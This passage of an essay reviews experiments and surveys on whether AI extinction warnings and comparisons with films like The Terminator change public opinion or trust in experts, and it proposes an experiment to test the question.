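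Only the fall of 0.42 fits the idea of distraction, and it did not recur when a larger group answered the same question. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for three or four results to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. When they adjusted for the number of hypotheses, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

The headlines about extinction made people consider AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, so the resemblance to films evidently did not stop them from taking the idea a little more seriously. But people in every group still considered immediate harms more likely.

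Even Hoes, whose findings help the people who warn about extinction, contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls the phrase obnoxious, but notes that any bias the phrase revealed would have favoured the opposite result.

The experiments rule out a large, immediate effect on what people say they are worried about, but not other kinds of distraction. Ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so a summit on extinction could displace one on biased hiring software even if every voter cared about both. Researchers would have to study budgets, laws and front pages to test that.

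### Before and after a warning

Longer texts seem to move opinion further than headlines. In May 2024, researchers funded by Georgia State University surveyed 3,165 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a control group read only a short definition. On a seven-point scale, the favourable article made people 0.40 points more positive about AI's effects on areas such as jobs, health care and education, and the unfavourable one made them 0.80 points more negative. The unfavourable article also raised support for regulation by 0.21 points and weakened confidence that science can solve almost any problem.

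These effects are probably real but may be somewhat overestimated. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than thirty seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to skip. This left 1,330 people in the control group and only 829 and 877 in the other two, so those who read the articles may already have been more patient or interested than the control group. The unfavourable article was also mostly about surveillance, errors and students who never learn to write. The study shows that bad news about AI persuades people, but not how they respond when an expert tells them that everyone could die.

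The "Doomsday" texts in Hou and colleagues' experiment on human-like language come closer. They were excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risk, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons in power. The 97 readers answered questions before and after reading.

Hou and colleagues assessed the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Readers came to see AI as worse for society, and the data fitted a change in this view about 147,000 times better than no change. Readers also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. But the result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to a takeover story. Views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed.

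The finding on safety tests is less secure than its factor suggests. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and they gave everyone the two sets in the same order. If the second set led to more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall even if the reading had no effect. The question about society was the same both times, so it doesn't have this problem.

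After reading the warnings, people also seemed to describe a chatbot in more human terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the factor was only 2.7, and elsewhere they call a factor of 2.9 weak.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

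Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The table leaves out the one person who had known nothing about the subject.

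| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These listeners were unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk based on a book with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question about extinction, half answered 5% or less. People who think such warnings are science fiction would mostly have stayed at home, so the event could not show whether Soares would have persuaded them.

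The survey also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because of the argument, and others because the people around them agreed with it or because they wanted to support the speaker. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the average change among those who stayed is too high. Kestin and Soares wrote the study themselves and acknowledge most of these limits. With a larger audience, they could have randomly assigned the people who registered to one of two evenings and surveyed everyone after the first. A difference between those who had heard the talk and those still waiting would then be good evidence of its effect.

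The figures for experts come from only ten people, two of whom lowered their estimates. Ten people are far too few to show that expertise makes people less prone to alarm, or that experts found the arguments weak.

### What public debaters disagree about

If the dispute over AI were mainly about whether warnings are fiction, people who argue about AI in public should often mention fiction. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what such people say on the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that often deal with AI. They used several language models to extract the guests' arguments from episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

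Of the guests' 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues compared each pessimistic argument with each optimistic one to find where they differed. About 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, such as whether a system without evolved instincts would have any motive to harm people. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about facts and 11% about values.

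The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will develop and whether people could recover from a mistake. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defences to improve with it, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy compares keeping a superhuman AI safe forever to building a perpetual motion machine, and thinks the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover. The history of cinema provides no evidence for either position.

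Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments about existential risk into 70 causal mechanisms, 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic. Only two of the 70 refer to fiction. Four speakers used the first, in which machines become hostile and attack their creators, as Skynet or Frankenstein's monster did. Two optimistic speakers used the second, in which a century of stories about robot takeovers has taught the public to fear a takeover. One speaker compared talk of doom to a new religion, arguing that people make something up when asked how it would happen.

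| Mechanism | Side | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI has goals with no place for humans | Pessimistic | 14 |
| Technology develops faster than people can control it | Pessimistic | 11 |
| Nobody has a credible path to superhuman AI soon | Optimistic | 10 |
| AI did not evolve, so it has no drive to dominate | Optimistic | 6 |
| Hostile machines rise up as in fiction | Pessimistic | 4 |
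| Fiction has taught people to be afraid | Optimistic | 2 |
| Talk of doom resembles a religion | Optimistic | 1 |

The counts for all 70 mechanisms total 216, and those that refer to fiction make up about 3%. The true share of remarks about films was probably higher, because the language models summarised each interview before extracting arguments and left out digressions, and a joke about the Terminator would often have counted as one. Fridman's guests also had two or three hours to explain themselves, mostly to a host with technical training, whereas people with thirty seconds on television may rely on films much more.

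The study also covers only the reasons people give, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone holds a view. A guest whose fear began with a film could have learned better arguments since. Still, the results show that dismissing the warnings as science fiction leaves most of the pessimists' stated arguments unanswered.

### The same warning with and without the Terminator

Piper and skluug disagree about whether an expert should reject or accept the comparison with *The Terminator*. An experiment could settle this, but none of the tests described so far in this section varied the comparison while keeping the warning the same.

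The 2020 experiment came closest to testing whether film villains affect trust in expert warnings. Some participants saw pictures of the Terminator and Ultron beside a frightening text, and others saw the same text without the pictures. But the text was a single sentence that began "Some say", so it didn't attribute the warning to an expert, and the researchers measured support for AI rather than trust in the warning.

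No published experiment seems to have compared how far people believe the same expert warning with and without science-fiction imagery. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show each participant, at random, one of four versions of a statement by a named computer scientist: one with no mention of films, one beneath a picture of the Terminator, one in which the scientist says the danger is nothing like the film, and one in which she says it is much like Skynet. Participants would then say how likely they thought the danger was, how far they trusted the scientist and whether they wanted the government to act.

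The researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version, or 6,400 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two versions. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. If Piper is right, people should trust the scientist least when she accepts the comparison or appears beneath the picture. If skluug is right, she should lose more trust by denying a likeness her readers can see for themselves.
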